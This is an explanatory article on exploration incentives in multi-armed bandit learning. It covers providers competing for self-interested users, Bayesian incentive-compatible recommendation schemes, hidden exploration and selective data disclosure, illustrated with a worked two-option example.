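# Exploration incentives when learning providers compete for self-interested users

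## Providers that learn from users who can leave

Search engines, recommender systems, news sites and online shops improve by learning from how people use them. A search engine, for example, uses clicks to find out whether a new ranking of results is any good. Companies sometimes deliberately give some visitors a version that looks worse on current evidence, because the evidence is thin and the version might turn out better. Economists and computer scientists call this *exploration*. Those visitors can expect a worse result today, but what the company learns helps later visitors. Over the past decade or so, theorists have studied whether companies still explore when dissatisfied visitors can go to a competitor.

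In these models, a *provider* picks an option for each visitor and learns from the result. A *user* is a self-interested person who receives the option and, where there are several providers, chooses among them. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) point out in *Competing Bandits* that users play three roles at once. They bring in revenue, supply the data the provider learns from, and decide where to go. When exploration drives a user away, the provider therefore loses both the revenue and the next data point, which a rival now collects. The rival improves, more users switch, and the provider has even fewer people to learn from. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral". A provider that never explores avoids this, but it may serve a mediocre option for years without finding out that it had a better one. Even a provider with no rival has a milder form of the problem, since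 its users may ignore its recommendations.

### Bandits, regret and instantaneous regret

The usual model of learning by trial is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently. In each round, an algorithm picks one of a fixed set of options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown at the start. It sees only the chosen option's reward, which is drawn at random around that option's average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site choosing a headline for each visitor, where the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Always showing the headline with the best record so far is *exploitation*, and showing another one to learn about it is *exploration*.

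The standard yardstick is *regret*, the reward lost by not always using the best option. If the best option has average reward μ* and the provider serves T users, then

regret = T · μ* − (expected total reward over the T users).

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with the number of users, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the provider loses as much on its millionth user as on its thousandth and has in effect stopped learning. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per user shrinks towards zero.

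Someone choosing between two providers has no interest in either one's lifetime total, only in the visit at hand. Aridor and colleagues therefore work with *Bayesian instantaneous regret*, or BIR, which is the expected loss at one particular user:

BIR(n) = E[ (average reward of the best option) − (reward of the provider's n-th user) ].

The expectation is over a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what everyone believes about the options before anyone has tried them. Summing BIR over the first T users gives regret averaged over the prior. The data feedback loop enters the mathematics through the index n, which counts only the provider's own users. Two providers running the same algorithm can therefore differ in quality. If 900 of the first 1,000 users went to one of them, the next user would face BIR(901) there and BIR(101) at the other.

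### Greedy, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

The *greedy algorithm* always picks the option with the highest expected reward on current data. It learns from its users' outcomes but never picks an option that looks worse in order to learn more. For many reasonable priors, its BIR never falls below some positive constant, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

*Epsilon-greedy* picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves greedily. In the simplest version, ε is fixed, say at one in ten. Every option then gets tried, but the provider keeps giving a tenth of its users random picks long after it knows which option is best, so BIR again stops short of zero. Letting ε shrink fixes this. If the n-th user faces a random pick with probability n^(−1/3), which is one in ten for the thousandth user, then BIR falls at the rate n^(−1/3), ignoring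 logarithmic factors, and regret grows like T^(2/3).

Epsilon-greedy still makes its random picks without regard to the results, though, so among them a hopeless option comes up as often as a promising one. *Thompson sampling*, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 with medical trials in mind, instead picks each option with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. It gradually stops picking a bad option as evidence against that option builds up. BIR then falls at the rate n^(−1/2) and regret grows like the square root of T. No algorithm can improve on that growth in the worst case.

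Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing BIR down to 0.01 takes about a million users at the rate n^(−1/3) and about ten thousand at n^(−1/2). But these rates describe the long run. Aridor and colleagues stress that algorithms that are better in the long run may do worse at the beginning, when poor performance does the most harm to a provider with a rival.

### A two-option example

For example, suppose each option has a fixed value that a single try reveals exactly. Option A is worth 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Option B is worth 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.45. The two values are independent.

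A greedy provider gives its first user A, since 0.5 is higher than 0.45, and that user expects 0.5. What happens next depends on A's actual value.

- If A is worth 0.6, the provider stays with A. B's mean of 0.45 can never tempt it away, so every later user gets 0.6.
- If A is worth 0.4, then B now looks better, and the second user gets B and expects 0.45. From the third user on the provider knows both values and serves the better one, which is 0.9 half the time and 0.4 half the time, or 0.65 on average.

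The second user therefore expects ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.525. The third and every later user expect ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.625.

A provider that has tried both options does better. When A is worth 0.6, it serves 0.9 or 0.6 with equal chance, for an average of 0.75, and when A is worth 0.4, it averages 0.65 as before. Overall, its users expect 0.7, which is 0.075 more than the greedy provider's users expect. The whole gap comes from the one-in-four chance that A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.9, because the greedy provider then never finds out about B.

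Thompson sampling instead gives the first user A or B with equal probability. This is because B is the better option exactly when it is worth 0.9, which has a prior probability of one half. The provider keeps choosing this way until it tries B. It then knows which option is better, because A's value always lies between B's two possible values.

| Expected reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Long run |
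|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.475 | 0.588 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.7 |
| Both options already tried | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

BIR is how far the expected reward falls below 0.7. For greedy, it is 0.2 for the first user, 0.175 for the second, and 0.075 for every user after that. For Thompson sampling, it starts at 0.225 and halves with each user. This is much faster than the general n^(−1/2) rate because one try reveals an option's reward here, whereas with noisy rewards a provider has to try each option many times. Over 1,000 users, total regret is about 75 for greedy and less than 0.5 for Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε of 0.1 falls between them, with a long-run expected reward of 0.6775 per user.

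Thompson sampling is worse only for the first user, and only by 0.025. That difference would hardly matter to a provider with no competitors, but when the provider has a rival, the first user may be the one who matters.

### How often greedy gets stuck

The example is somewhat contrived, but the failure is general. Slivkins (2024) proves in *Exploration and Persuasion* that with two options, the probability that the greedy algorithm never tries the one with the lower prior mean is at least the difference between the two prior means.

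The argument tracks Z, the expected lead of the first option over the second given the data so far. Greedy tries the second option only once Z is zero or below. New results move Z up or down, but because Z is a correct forecast, its expected change is always zero. So if we stop each run when greedy first tries the second option, or at the end if it never does, the average final Z equals the initial lead. Runs in which greedy tries the second option contribute zero or less to that average, so the runs in which it never does must contribute at least the initial lead. Since Z is at most 1, the total probability of those runs must be at least the initial lead. In the two-option example, Z stops at 0.15 when A is worth 0.6 and at −0.05 when A is worth 0.4, which averages to the initial lead of 0.05. Greedy never tries B with probability one half, ten times the guaranteed minimum, so the bound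 can be very loose.

If the two options' values are independent and could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over the prior, grows in proportion to the number of users.

Starting with more data helps less than one might hope. A version of greedy that knows no prior and compares average results so far can also get stuck on the wrong option after an unlucky start. Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, found that the probability of this scales with the difference in average reward between the two options. Slivkins and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy succeeds and when it gets stuck in problems where results on one option carry information about others. Where they carry none, greedy typically gets stuck. Greedy can also do well when users differ enough that serving them produces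 varied data without deliberate exploration, or when a great many options are close to the best.

Learning can fail even when users make repeated choices and have their own reasons to explore, like someone who asks an AI system for several drafts of a CV. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a model where each user makes several choices in a row, sees all earlier users' results and incurs a small penalty per try. For any fixed number of choices per user, there is a positive probability that users as a group give up on the better option after a few tries, whether each of them cares about the total, the best or the worst of their own results. The model is narrow (two options, rewards of 0 or 1, a particular family of priors), but the conclusion that somebody has to explore on purpose looks fairly solid.

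### Where the question came from

Early work, from about 2013 to 2015, studied how a single provider could get self-interested people to try things for the benefit of others. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry opened the subject with a 2013 conference paper, and Yeon-Koo Che and Johannes Hörner had a working paper on a related model the same year. In 2014, Peter Frazier and co-authors proposed paying users to explore. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) used no payments and relied on the provider knowing past results that users do not. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) examined whether competition pushes providers towards better exploration algorithms and proved the first theorems. Guy Aridor and co-authors added simulations in 2019, and a 2020 paper combined the theorems and simulations. The journal version,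 *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*.

### What the models vary

In the basic competitive model, two providers face the same bandit problem. Each commits to an algorithm before the first user arrives and does not adjust it in response to its rival. Each tries to maximize its *market share*, the number of users who choose it. Aridor and colleagues defend the lack of reaction on practical grounds, arguing that exploration is hard enough to deploy without reacting to a rival and that a competitor's algorithm is rarely public. The results depend on a few further assumptions.

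Each user estimates the reward at each provider and compares the estimates. Under *HardMax*, users always choose the provider with the higher estimate, so a provider that falls slightly behind loses everyone, and the greedy algorithm wins the competition. In *HardMax with random users*, a fixed fraction of users instead pick a provider at random, so a provider that has fallen behind still gets some data. Under *SoftMax*, the chance of choosing a provider rises smoothly with its advantage, so a provider that is slightly behind loses only a few users.

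Most of the models assume *myopic* users, who care only about the reward from their current visit. The usual justification is that one person has too little influence on a large system for planning around it to be worthwhile. But a patient user who expects to return may accept a poor result now from a provider that will use it to serve them better later.

In the theorems on competition, users know the prior, both algorithms and their own place in the arrival order, but they don't see other users' results. This assumption keeps the theory tractable because each algorithm can be summarized by its Bayesian instantaneous regret (BIR). In the simulations, by contrast, users see only a reputation score for each provider, which is the average reward of its recent users. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu left it as a major open question whether a model could let users see other users' results and still yield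 clean theorems.

Each provider normally learns only from its own users, so losing a user means losing data as well as revenue. If providers shared their results, a provider that lost a user would lose only the revenue. It would also have less reason to explore, because it could wait for its rival to explore and learn from the results. Economists have studied this kind of free-riding since the late 1990s, in models where people experiment at the same time and see each other's results.

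Aridor and colleagues leave prices out of their model because many online platforms rely on advertising or cheap subscriptions and compete mainly on quality. In an older line of economics, starting with Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki in 1997, firms set prices while buyers are still learning how good a new product is. In these models, a firm can charge less to encourage people to try an uncertain product. The price affects how many people try it, and so how much everyone learns, but the firm cannot choose which of several designs to test on them.

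## One provider whose users may ignore its recommendations

A provider with no rival keeps its users whatever it does, but it usually cannot make them follow its recommendations. A restaurant site, for example, learns about a restaurant only if somebody eats there, and a user who dislikes the suggestion can pick another place. Kremer, Mansour and Perry, who began this line of work, mainly studied two options whose rewards never vary between tries. Mansour and colleagues extended their work to noisy rewards and any fixed number of options.

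In the basic model, users arrive one at a time. Each receives a recommendation, chooses any option, collects a reward and never returns. The provider sees each user's choice and reward, but other users don't. Everyone shares the same prior, and each user knows their place in line. The provider announces its recommendation algorithm before the first user arrives and then sticks to it. It aims to maximize users' total reward, so its interests match those of users as a group. It doesn't pay users to follow its recommendations, though other models allow payments, and users have no other source of information.

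A myopic user does not benefit from what later users learn from a trial, so someone who learns nothing from the provider picks the option with the highest prior mean. If the provider publishes every past result, its users together carry out the greedy algorithm. If it keeps the results private, users have a reason to follow its recommendations, and it can include a few trials among recommendations that are good for them. Economists call the provider's advantage *information asymmetry*.

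### The incentive-compatibility condition

A recommendation algorithm is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* (BIC) if no user can expect to gain by doing something other than what it recommends:

E[ μᵢ − μⱼ | Iₜ = i ] ≥ 0

for every user t, every option i that the provider might recommend to that user, and every other option j. Here μᵢ is the average reward of option i and Iₜ is the recommendation to user t. The expectation takes for granted that earlier users followed their recommendations. Mansour and colleagues assume that a user who is indifferent follows too.

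The formula conditions on the recommendation because users can learn from it. With three options, a user who is sent to C may infer that A has performed poorly and switch to B. So it is not enough that users do better on average by following recommendations than by picking the prior favourite. The formula does not account for a rival with better advice, because a user's only alternative is to choose alone.

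In this model, the provider loses nothing by sending users only a recommendation, with no reasons or data. For any richer message, the provider can work out which option the user would choose after reading it and recommend that option instead. Following the recommendation is still the user's best choice. This argument, a version of the revelation principle, requires that the provider know its users' prior exactly and that users reason perfectly.

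### Hiding a trial in the two-option example

A is worth 0.4 or 0.6 and B is worth 0 or 0.9, each with equal probability, and one try reveals an option's value. User 1 knows that the provider has no data yet, so they would ignore a recommendation of B, whose expected value is 0.45, and choose A, whose expected value is 0.5. The provider therefore recommends A and learns its value.

For user 2, the provider uses the following rule. If A turned out to be worth 0.4, it recommends B. If A turned out to be worth 0.6, it recommends B with probability q and A otherwise. A user who hears "B" cannot tell which case applies. Weighting B's expected lead over A by the probability of each case gives the BIC condition:

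½ × (0.45 − 0.4) + ½ × q × (0.45 − 0.6) ≥ 0.

This simplifies to 0.025 ≥ 0.075q, so q can be at most 1/3. At that value, a user who hears "B" believes with probability 3/4 that A was worth only 0.4, so A's expected value drops to 0.45, the same as B's.

For user 3, the provider recommends B whenever it knows that B is better, and also whenever nobody has tried B yet. A user who hears "B" could be in one of three situations:

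- A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.9 (probability 1/4, and B leads by 0.5).
- A is worth 0.6, user 2 tried B anyway, and B is worth 0.9 (probability 1/12, and B leads by 0.3).
- A is worth 0.6 and B is still untried (probability 1/3, and B trails by 0.15).

The weighted sum is 0.125 + 0.025 − 0.05 = 0.1, which is positive, so user 3 follows the recommendation. From user 4 on, the provider knows both values and recommends the better option.

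| Expected reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 onwards | Total regret, 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (users see all past results) | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.625 | about 75 |
| BIC schedule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Provider could force B on user 1 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The last row shows what a provider could do if users could not refuse its recommendations. A single forced trial of B would be enough, because B's value alone determines which option is better. In this example, respecting users' freedom to refuse causes a one-time loss of 0.25, while letting them choose without recommendations causes a loss of 0.075 on every visit.

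This leaves users 2 and 3 each expecting 0.025 less than under full disclosure, and user 2 expects exactly the 0.5 that A offers without any advice. They follow the recommendations because they cannot see the data that would let them do better. If user 2 could see that A had yielded 0.6, they would ignore any recommendation of B, and the chance of trying B on that visit would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Slivkins proves that no message could raise that chance above 2/3.

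The schedule also depends on the provider committing to it. Once the provider has seen A yield 0.6, it would prefer to send user 2 to B for certain. If users suspected that q was 1/2, the left side of the condition would be 0.025 − 0.0375, which is negative, and a user told to take B would take A instead.

### Which options users can be persuaded to try

In the example, the provider can persuade users to try B only because A might disappoint. Suppose instead that everyone already knows that A is worth exactly 0.5. When the provider first recommends B, nobody has tried it, so the recommendation cannot reflect any knowledge of B. The user expects 0.45 from B and a sure 0.5 from A, and therefore refuses. B is still untried, so the same holds for every later user, and nobody ever tries it. Every user gets 0.5, although B is worth 0.9 half the time, and the average loss stays at 0.2 per visit.

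Mansour and colleagues show that this is essentially the only obstacle when there are two options. A provider can get people to try the less promising option if some finite number of results on the favourite could make the other one look better. When the options' values are independent, the favourite's value must have some chance of being below the other option's prior mean. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) extends the result to any number of independent options. Except for some degenerate priors, a provider can get people to try a given option exactly when every other option has some chance of being worth less than the given option's prior mean.

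For a given mean, this condition doesn't depend on how good the untried option might turn out to be. Users are as willing to try an option that is certainly worth 0.45 as one that has a mean of 0.45 but could be worth 0.9, even though only the second is worth exploring.

Correlation between options can also block exploration. Suppose a shop sells an old and a new edition of a product, and the difference in quality between them is independent of the old edition's quality. If people expect the new edition to be worse, no number of sales of the old one will change that expectation, so nobody tries the new one.

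Mansour and colleagues consider medical trials as one application. A trial comparing a new drug with a standard treatment would fail the condition if everyone knew the standard treatment's success rate precisely and expected the new drug to do worse. But they note that the success rate is often uncertain, because it may depend on which patients take part. They also see an advantage over paying participants, since payment may attract poorer patients and so distort the sample. They call the application highly idealized, and trusting a recommendation that comes without reasons is a lot to ask of patients.

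### Hidden exploration when rewards are noisy

In practice, one try gives little information about an option, so the provider needs many tries of each. Mansour and colleagues describe a simple method they call hidden exploration for collecting k tries of each of two options.

1. The provider recommends the favourite, A, to an initial group of users.
2. It works out which option looks better given their results.
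3. It divides the following users into k blocks of L users. In each block it picks one user at random and recommends B to that person. Everyone else in the block gets the option that looked better in step 2.

Someone who hears "B" does not know whether they are the randomly chosen user or whether the early results favoured B. To see how large L must be, let X be B's expected lead over A given the initial group's results. If X is positive, the whole block hears "B". Otherwise only one user in L does. Following is worthwhile if the expected gain in the good case covers 1/L of the expected loss in the bad case, and this rearranges to

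L ≥ 1 + (prior mean of A − prior mean of B) / E[ max(X, 0) ].

In the two-option example, X is 0.05 or −0.15 with equal probability, so E[max(X, 0)] is 0.025 and L must be at least 1 + 0.05/0.025 = 3. One user in three can be a trial, which matches the limit of 1/3 on q.

The same trick works for any bandit algorithm. After the provider has collected a few tries of every option, it again divides users into blocks. One random user per block gets whatever the chosen algorithm (Thompson sampling, say) would pick next, and the algorithm learns from that user alone. The others get the option that looks best on all data from earlier blocks. If the blocks are long enough, the combined algorithm is BIC, whichever algorithm the provider started with. Its regret, averaged over the prior, satisfies

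regret after t users ≤ L × (original algorithm's regret after t/L users) + a constant for the initial tries.

This is because the original algorithm runs L times more slowly, while the other users in each block do at least as well on average as the one who follows the algorithm. If the original regret grows like √t, the bound becomes L × √(t/L) = √L × √t. So with blocks of 100 users, apart from the initial tries, regret is at most about ten times as large and grows at the same rate.

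The provider's aim can even differ from its users'. It might want to identify the worst options so that a regulator can ban them, or it might earn more on some products than others. Users still have no reason to ignore its recommendations, because the block is long enough to make following them worthwhile.

This generality has two drawbacks. The necessary block length depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large even with two options, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options. The provider must also know the full prior. Mansour and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that needs only the ranking of the options by prior mean, a rough estimate of the lowest prior mean and a large enough threshold. Users may then hold different priors, as long as they agree on the ranking and each prior fits the provider's figures. The algorithm drops weak options as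 evidence against them builds up, and its regret grows like √T, compared with T^(2/3) for Kremer, Mansour and Perry's method for noisy rewards, which fixed its trials in advance. For a million users, that is roughly 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Thompson sampling and the cost of the constraint

Mansour and colleagues designed both of their algorithms to satisfy the BIC condition. Sellke and Slivkins asked when an ordinary algorithm satisfies it without modification. For independent options, they prove that Thompson sampling is BIC from the first user if all options have the same prior mean. In the two-option example, Thompson sampling is not BIC from the first user, because a first user who hears "B" would rather have A. It would be if the good version of B were worth 1 instead of 0.9, since the two prior means would then be equal.

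When the prior means differ, Thompson sampling becomes BIC once the provider has enough samples of every option. A number of samples per option proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² is sufficient. Here ε is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] over all pairs of options, and δ is the smallest probability that any given option is the best. Both are small when an option is almost certainly bad under the prior. The proof uses the fact that more data makes Thompson sampling's recommendations more reliable, so if it is BIC for one user, it is BIC for the next. The provider has to announce in advance when it will switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could infer something about the early results from the timing.

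So the constraint does harm only while the provider collects the initial tries. Collecting them through hidden exploration with fixed blocks can be extremely slow. Suppose A is worth 0.4 with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise slightly more than 0.5, so that its mean is still 0.5. The formula for L then gives 101, so the provider can use only one user in 101 for a trial.

A provider can do much better by making use of what earlier trials may have revealed. User 2 will accept only about a 1% chance of being a guinea pig. But by user 3 there is some chance that user 2 tried B and found it to be worth 0.9, which makes a recommendation of B better news and lets the provider hide more trials behind it. Repeating the calculation from the two-option example for each user in turn gives these probabilities that somebody has tried B:

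| After user | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that B has been tried | 2% | 11% | 54% | 100% |

If A had only a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 0.4, fixed blocks would need about a million users each. With compounding, the provider could guarantee a trial by user 11.

Sellke and Slivkins built an algorithm on this principle for noisy rewards, which runs in phases of many users. The number of users it needs typically grows only polynomially with the number of options, but it grows exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. No BIC algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general.

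The argument for this limit is short. Whenever the provider recommends B, B must look at least as good as A on average. Adding this up over all T users gives E[ N × (μ_B − μ_A) ] ≥ 0, where N is the number of times the provider recommends B. The most favourable case is one recommendation when B is worse and T recommendations when B is better. Hence, for a provider that is sure to try B,

T ≥ E[ max(μ_A − μ_B, 0) ] / E[ max(μ_B − μ_A, 0) ].

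If users think the odds are a billion to one against B being better, the provider needs about a billion users to guarantee one trial of B.

The lower bound depends on how much better B might be, and it stays small in the example above, where A is almost certainly worth about 0.5 but B could be worth 0.9. Sellke and Slivkins prove a similar result for a standard family of priors, in which the strength of a belief corresponds to a number of imaginary past results. When one option is well known and the rest are new, the number of users needed grows only polynomially with the strength of beliefs about the well-known one. If two or more options are well known and their prior means clearly differ, the number again grows exponentially. It is therefore much easier to get people to try a new restaurant in a town with one famous restaurant than a restaurant that everybody is already confident is bad.

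### Showing users selected past results

Real users may not behave like the users in these models. They may distrust a recommendation that comes without evidence, or resent the possibility that the provider is using them to explore. Checking that an algorithm is BIC requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and advanced probability, so most users would have to trust that it is.

In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the provider shows each user the choices and results of some earlier users instead of a recommendation. The provider fixes who sees whom before any results come in, so it cannot select results to favor a particular option. Anyone who sees an earlier user's result also sees everything that user saw, and so doesn't need to guess why they chose as they did. Users only have to look at average results and pick an option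 that looks good. Their estimates may be optimistic or pessimistic within a margin of error that shrinks as the data grow.

In the simplest version, the provider splits early users into many small focus groups. Members of a group see only the results of earlier members of the same group. Each group behaves greedily and may settle on the wrong option, but an option that gets an unlucky start in one group gets a fair chance in another. Everyone who arrives after the focus groups sees all the results. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with about T^(2/3) groups, regret also grows like T^(2/3).

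This version uses the same number of early users to explore whether the options are close or far apart. A better one adds a middle group of users who each see the results of several focus groups. If one option is clearly better, they all choose it. If the options are close, chance differences in the results lead some of them to try each one, which gives the provider more data when it needs more. With several such layers, Immorlica and colleagues reach the best possible growth rate for a fixed number of options, even though the provider decides in advance which earlier results each user sees.

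The method works only if rewards are noisy. In the two-option example, it would achieve nothing when A is worth 0.6, because every focus group would try A, see the same 0.6 and stay with it. Immorlica and colleagues assume that rewards are 0 or 1 and that every option's average lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so any option can give poor results by chance. The method still involves information asymmetry, since members of a focus group might choose differently if they could see the other groups' results.

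### Users without a shared prior or a known place in line

Some of the most recent work drops the assumption that users know their place in line. Mansour and colleagues treat that assumption as harmless because an algorithm that is BIC for users who know their place is also BIC for users who do not. The reverse is false, so a provider can use a wider range of algorithms when users are unsure of their place.

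Suppose the first two users in the two-option example don't know which of them came first. The provider sends the first to B, then sends the second to whichever option is better. A user who hears "B" may be first, in which case B trails by 0.05 on average, or second, in which case B is worth 0.9 and leads by 0.4. The weighted sum, ½ × (−0.05) + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.075, is positive, so the user follows the recommendation. This works even if everyone knows that A is worth exactly 0.5, although a provider could then never get anyone to try B if users knew their place.

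Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, build a general theory on this kind of uncertainty. They start from *swap regret*, the total users would have gained by consistently replacing one recommendation with another option, such as taking A whenever they heard "B". If swap regret is low over some stretch of users, following the recommendation was close to the best policy on average over that stretch. A user who could be anywhere in the stretch faces that average, so following is close to best for them too, whatever they believe about the options.

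The provider therefore needs an algorithm with low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of users, and such algorithms exist. A stretch must be longer than about √T. With a million users, this requires each user to be unsure of their place in the order by at least 500 or so in either direction, which seems realistic for a large website. The provider doesn't need to know users' priors, which may contradict each other. Users may also believe that the options' rewards drift slowly over time.

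In exchange, Ramalingam and colleagues get a weaker guarantee. If everyone else follows the recommendations, a user can gain at most a little by deviating. The guarantee also requires each user to think that every option has some real chance of being clearly the best. The bound on the gain from deviating is inversely proportional to that chance, so the guarantee is most useful when users give every option a fair chance. For example, the bound is ten times looser for an option with a 1% chance than for one with a 10% chance.

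Other recent work gives users and options more structure. In linear models, an option's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, so trying one option also gives information about others. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) is about persuading users to explore in such a model without needing too many of them. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) is about users whose features are private and who may misreport them. It modifies Thompson sampling by solving a small optimization problem for each user, so that users do not gain by lying.

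Finally, a user who makes several choices in a row has a personal reason to explore. In the two-option example, two choices are enough. Starting with B gives an expected 0.45 and then 0.7, for a total of 1.15, while starting with A and then choosing greedily gives 0.5 + 0.525 = 1.025. The user therefore tries B first, and everyone who sees the result benefits. This works because one try fully reveals an option's value. With noisy rewards, each user's few choices reveal very little. Banihashem and colleagues show in a 2026 model that users can then give up on the better option as a group, which makes regret averaged over the prior grow in proportion to the number of users. They describe this as the typical outcome rather than a worst case.

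## Two providers and users who always choose the better one

A user facing a single provider can follow its recommendation or choose alone, which is a weak alternative for someone with no data. A second provider gives the user another option, backed by its own data. The hidden trials of the previous section work because each user still does at least as well as they would alone, but that may not be enough to keep users who can switch to another provider.

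### The duopoly game

In the basic competitive model of Aridor and colleagues, two providers face the same bandit problem, and each commits to an algorithm in advance to win as many users as it can. Users cannot turn down the option a provider picks for them, so their only way to avoid a trial is to go to the other provider. Only the chosen provider sees the reward, and the other doesn't learn that a user arrived.

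Users know the prior, both providers' algorithms and their own place in line, but they don't know the earlier results or how many earlier users chose each provider.

Write rewᵢ(n) for the expected reward of provider i's n-th user, averaged over the prior, and nᵢ(t) for the number of users who chose provider i before user t. User t's *posterior mean reward* for provider i is

PMRᵢ(t) = E[ rewᵢ(nᵢ(t) + 1) ].

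The expectation is over nᵢ(t), which the user infers from the two algorithms and the way earlier users choose. Under HardMax, the user chooses the provider with the higher PMR, breaking ties with a fair coin. Since rewᵢ(n) is the expected reward of the best option minus the provider's BIR at its n-th user, this amounts to choosing the provider with the lower expected BIR.

The model also assumes that every option has some chance of being strictly the best, and that no possible sequence of results leaves two options with the same expected reward.

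### The theorem and its two lemmas

An algorithm deviates from greedy at step n if, after some run of results that could occur under both algorithms, it may pick a different option for its n-th user than greedy would. Aridor and colleagues prove that if one provider is greedy and the other first deviates from greedy at step n₀, every user from number n₀ onwards chooses the greedy provider.

The first lemma is that the first deviation from the greedy algorithm, at step n₀, lowers the expected reward at that step. The two algorithms behave identically before step n₀, so they face the same distribution of past results. At step n₀, the greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best given those results, while the other algorithm sometimes picks a different one. No two options look equally good, so the different pick is strictly worse, which makes the average over all possible past results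 strictly lower.

The second lemma is that a provider that falls behind never catches up. Suppose user t expects more from the greedy provider and goes there. The other provider gains no data, so it offers user t + 1 what it offered user t. The greedy provider gains one result, which cannot lower its expected reward because it could always ignore that result and make the same choice. User t + 1 therefore goes there too, and so does every later user. Aridor and colleagues call this the "sudden-death" property. It holds whenever the leading provider's algorithm is *Bayesian-monotone*, meaning that its expected reward never falls as it serves more users. Thompson sampling is Bayesian-monotone if the options are independent.

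One step remains, because the first lemma is about a provider's own n₀-th user and the theorem is about the n₀-th user overall. The first n₀ − 1 users see two identical offers and toss coins. User n₀ would meet the deviation only if all n₀ − 1 of them happened to pick the deviating provider, which has probability (1/2)^(n₀−1). In every other case the two providers look the same. So

PMR of greedy − PMR of the other provider = (1/2)^(n₀−1) × (gap in expected reward at step n₀).

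This difference is positive, which is all that HardMax requires, but it can be extremely small. If a provider behaves greedily for 20 users and would explore only on its 21st, user 21 perceives a difference of less than one in a million, and every user from then on leaves because of it. No real user could make that comparison. The theorem is best read as the limiting case of very sensitive users, and softer choice rules give quite different answers.

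### Greedy against the BIC schedule

In the two-option example, A is worth 0.4 or 0.6 and B is worth 0 or 0.9. Suppose one provider is greedy and its rival runs the BIC schedule from the previous section. The greedy provider's first two users expect 0.5 and 0.525, and later users expect 0.625. The rival's first three users expect 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and later users expect 0.7. The algorithms first differ at the second user. If A turned out to be worth 0.6, the greedy provider stays with A, while its rival sends the user to B, whose expected value is 0.45, with probability 1/3. This lowers the second user's expected reward by ½ × ⅓ × 0.15 = 0.025, from 0.525 to 0.5.

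User 1 expects a reward of 0.5 from either provider and picks one by tossing a coin. User 2 doesn't know which one User 1 picked. There is a ½ chance that the greedy provider has served User 1, so User 2 expects ½ × 0.525 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5125 from it. User 2 expects 0.5 from the other provider whether or not it has served User 1, and therefore chooses the greedy one. User 3 can work this out, and so knows that the greedy provider has served one or two users.

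| Expected reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy provider | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Provider with the BIC schedule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choice | coin toss | greedy | greedy | greedy |

The rival gets an average of 0.5 users out of 1,000. No user makes a mistake, because a provider that has served at most one person offers only 0.5. But if the first three users had all chosen the rival, it would have offered every later user 0.7. Compared with choosing the greedy provider, those three would have lost a total of 0.05, and each later user would have gained 0.075.

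Thompson sampling does worse still. Its first user expects 0.475 against 0.5, so n₀ is 1 and it never gets a single user.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that rules out ties between options. Suppose the good version of B is worth 1 instead of 0.9, so that both options have a prior mean of 0.5, and suppose the greedy provider starts with A. Thompson sampling then offers the first user the same expected reward as the greedy provider and learns faster. User 2 expects 0.625 from Thompson sampling and 0.55 from the greedy provider, and Thompson sampling takes the whole market from then on. If the good version is worth 0.9999, Thompson sampling's expected reward for user 1 is 0.000025 lower, and it loses that user and every later one. Aridor and colleagues justify the assumption by showing, for two common families of priors, that a tiny random change to the prior removes such ties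 almost surely. The theorem is therefore very general, but the outcome is still sensitive to differences that nobody would notice.

### Why both providers choose greedy

A provider's algorithm is *weakly dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative against every possible rival and strictly better against some. The greedy algorithm is weakly dominant for market share. Against a rival that first deviates from greedy at step n₀, a greedy provider gets on average half of the first n₀ − 1 users and all of the rest. No algorithm can do better, because none can offer users more than the rival does while the rival is greedy, so a provider can get at most half of those early users on average.

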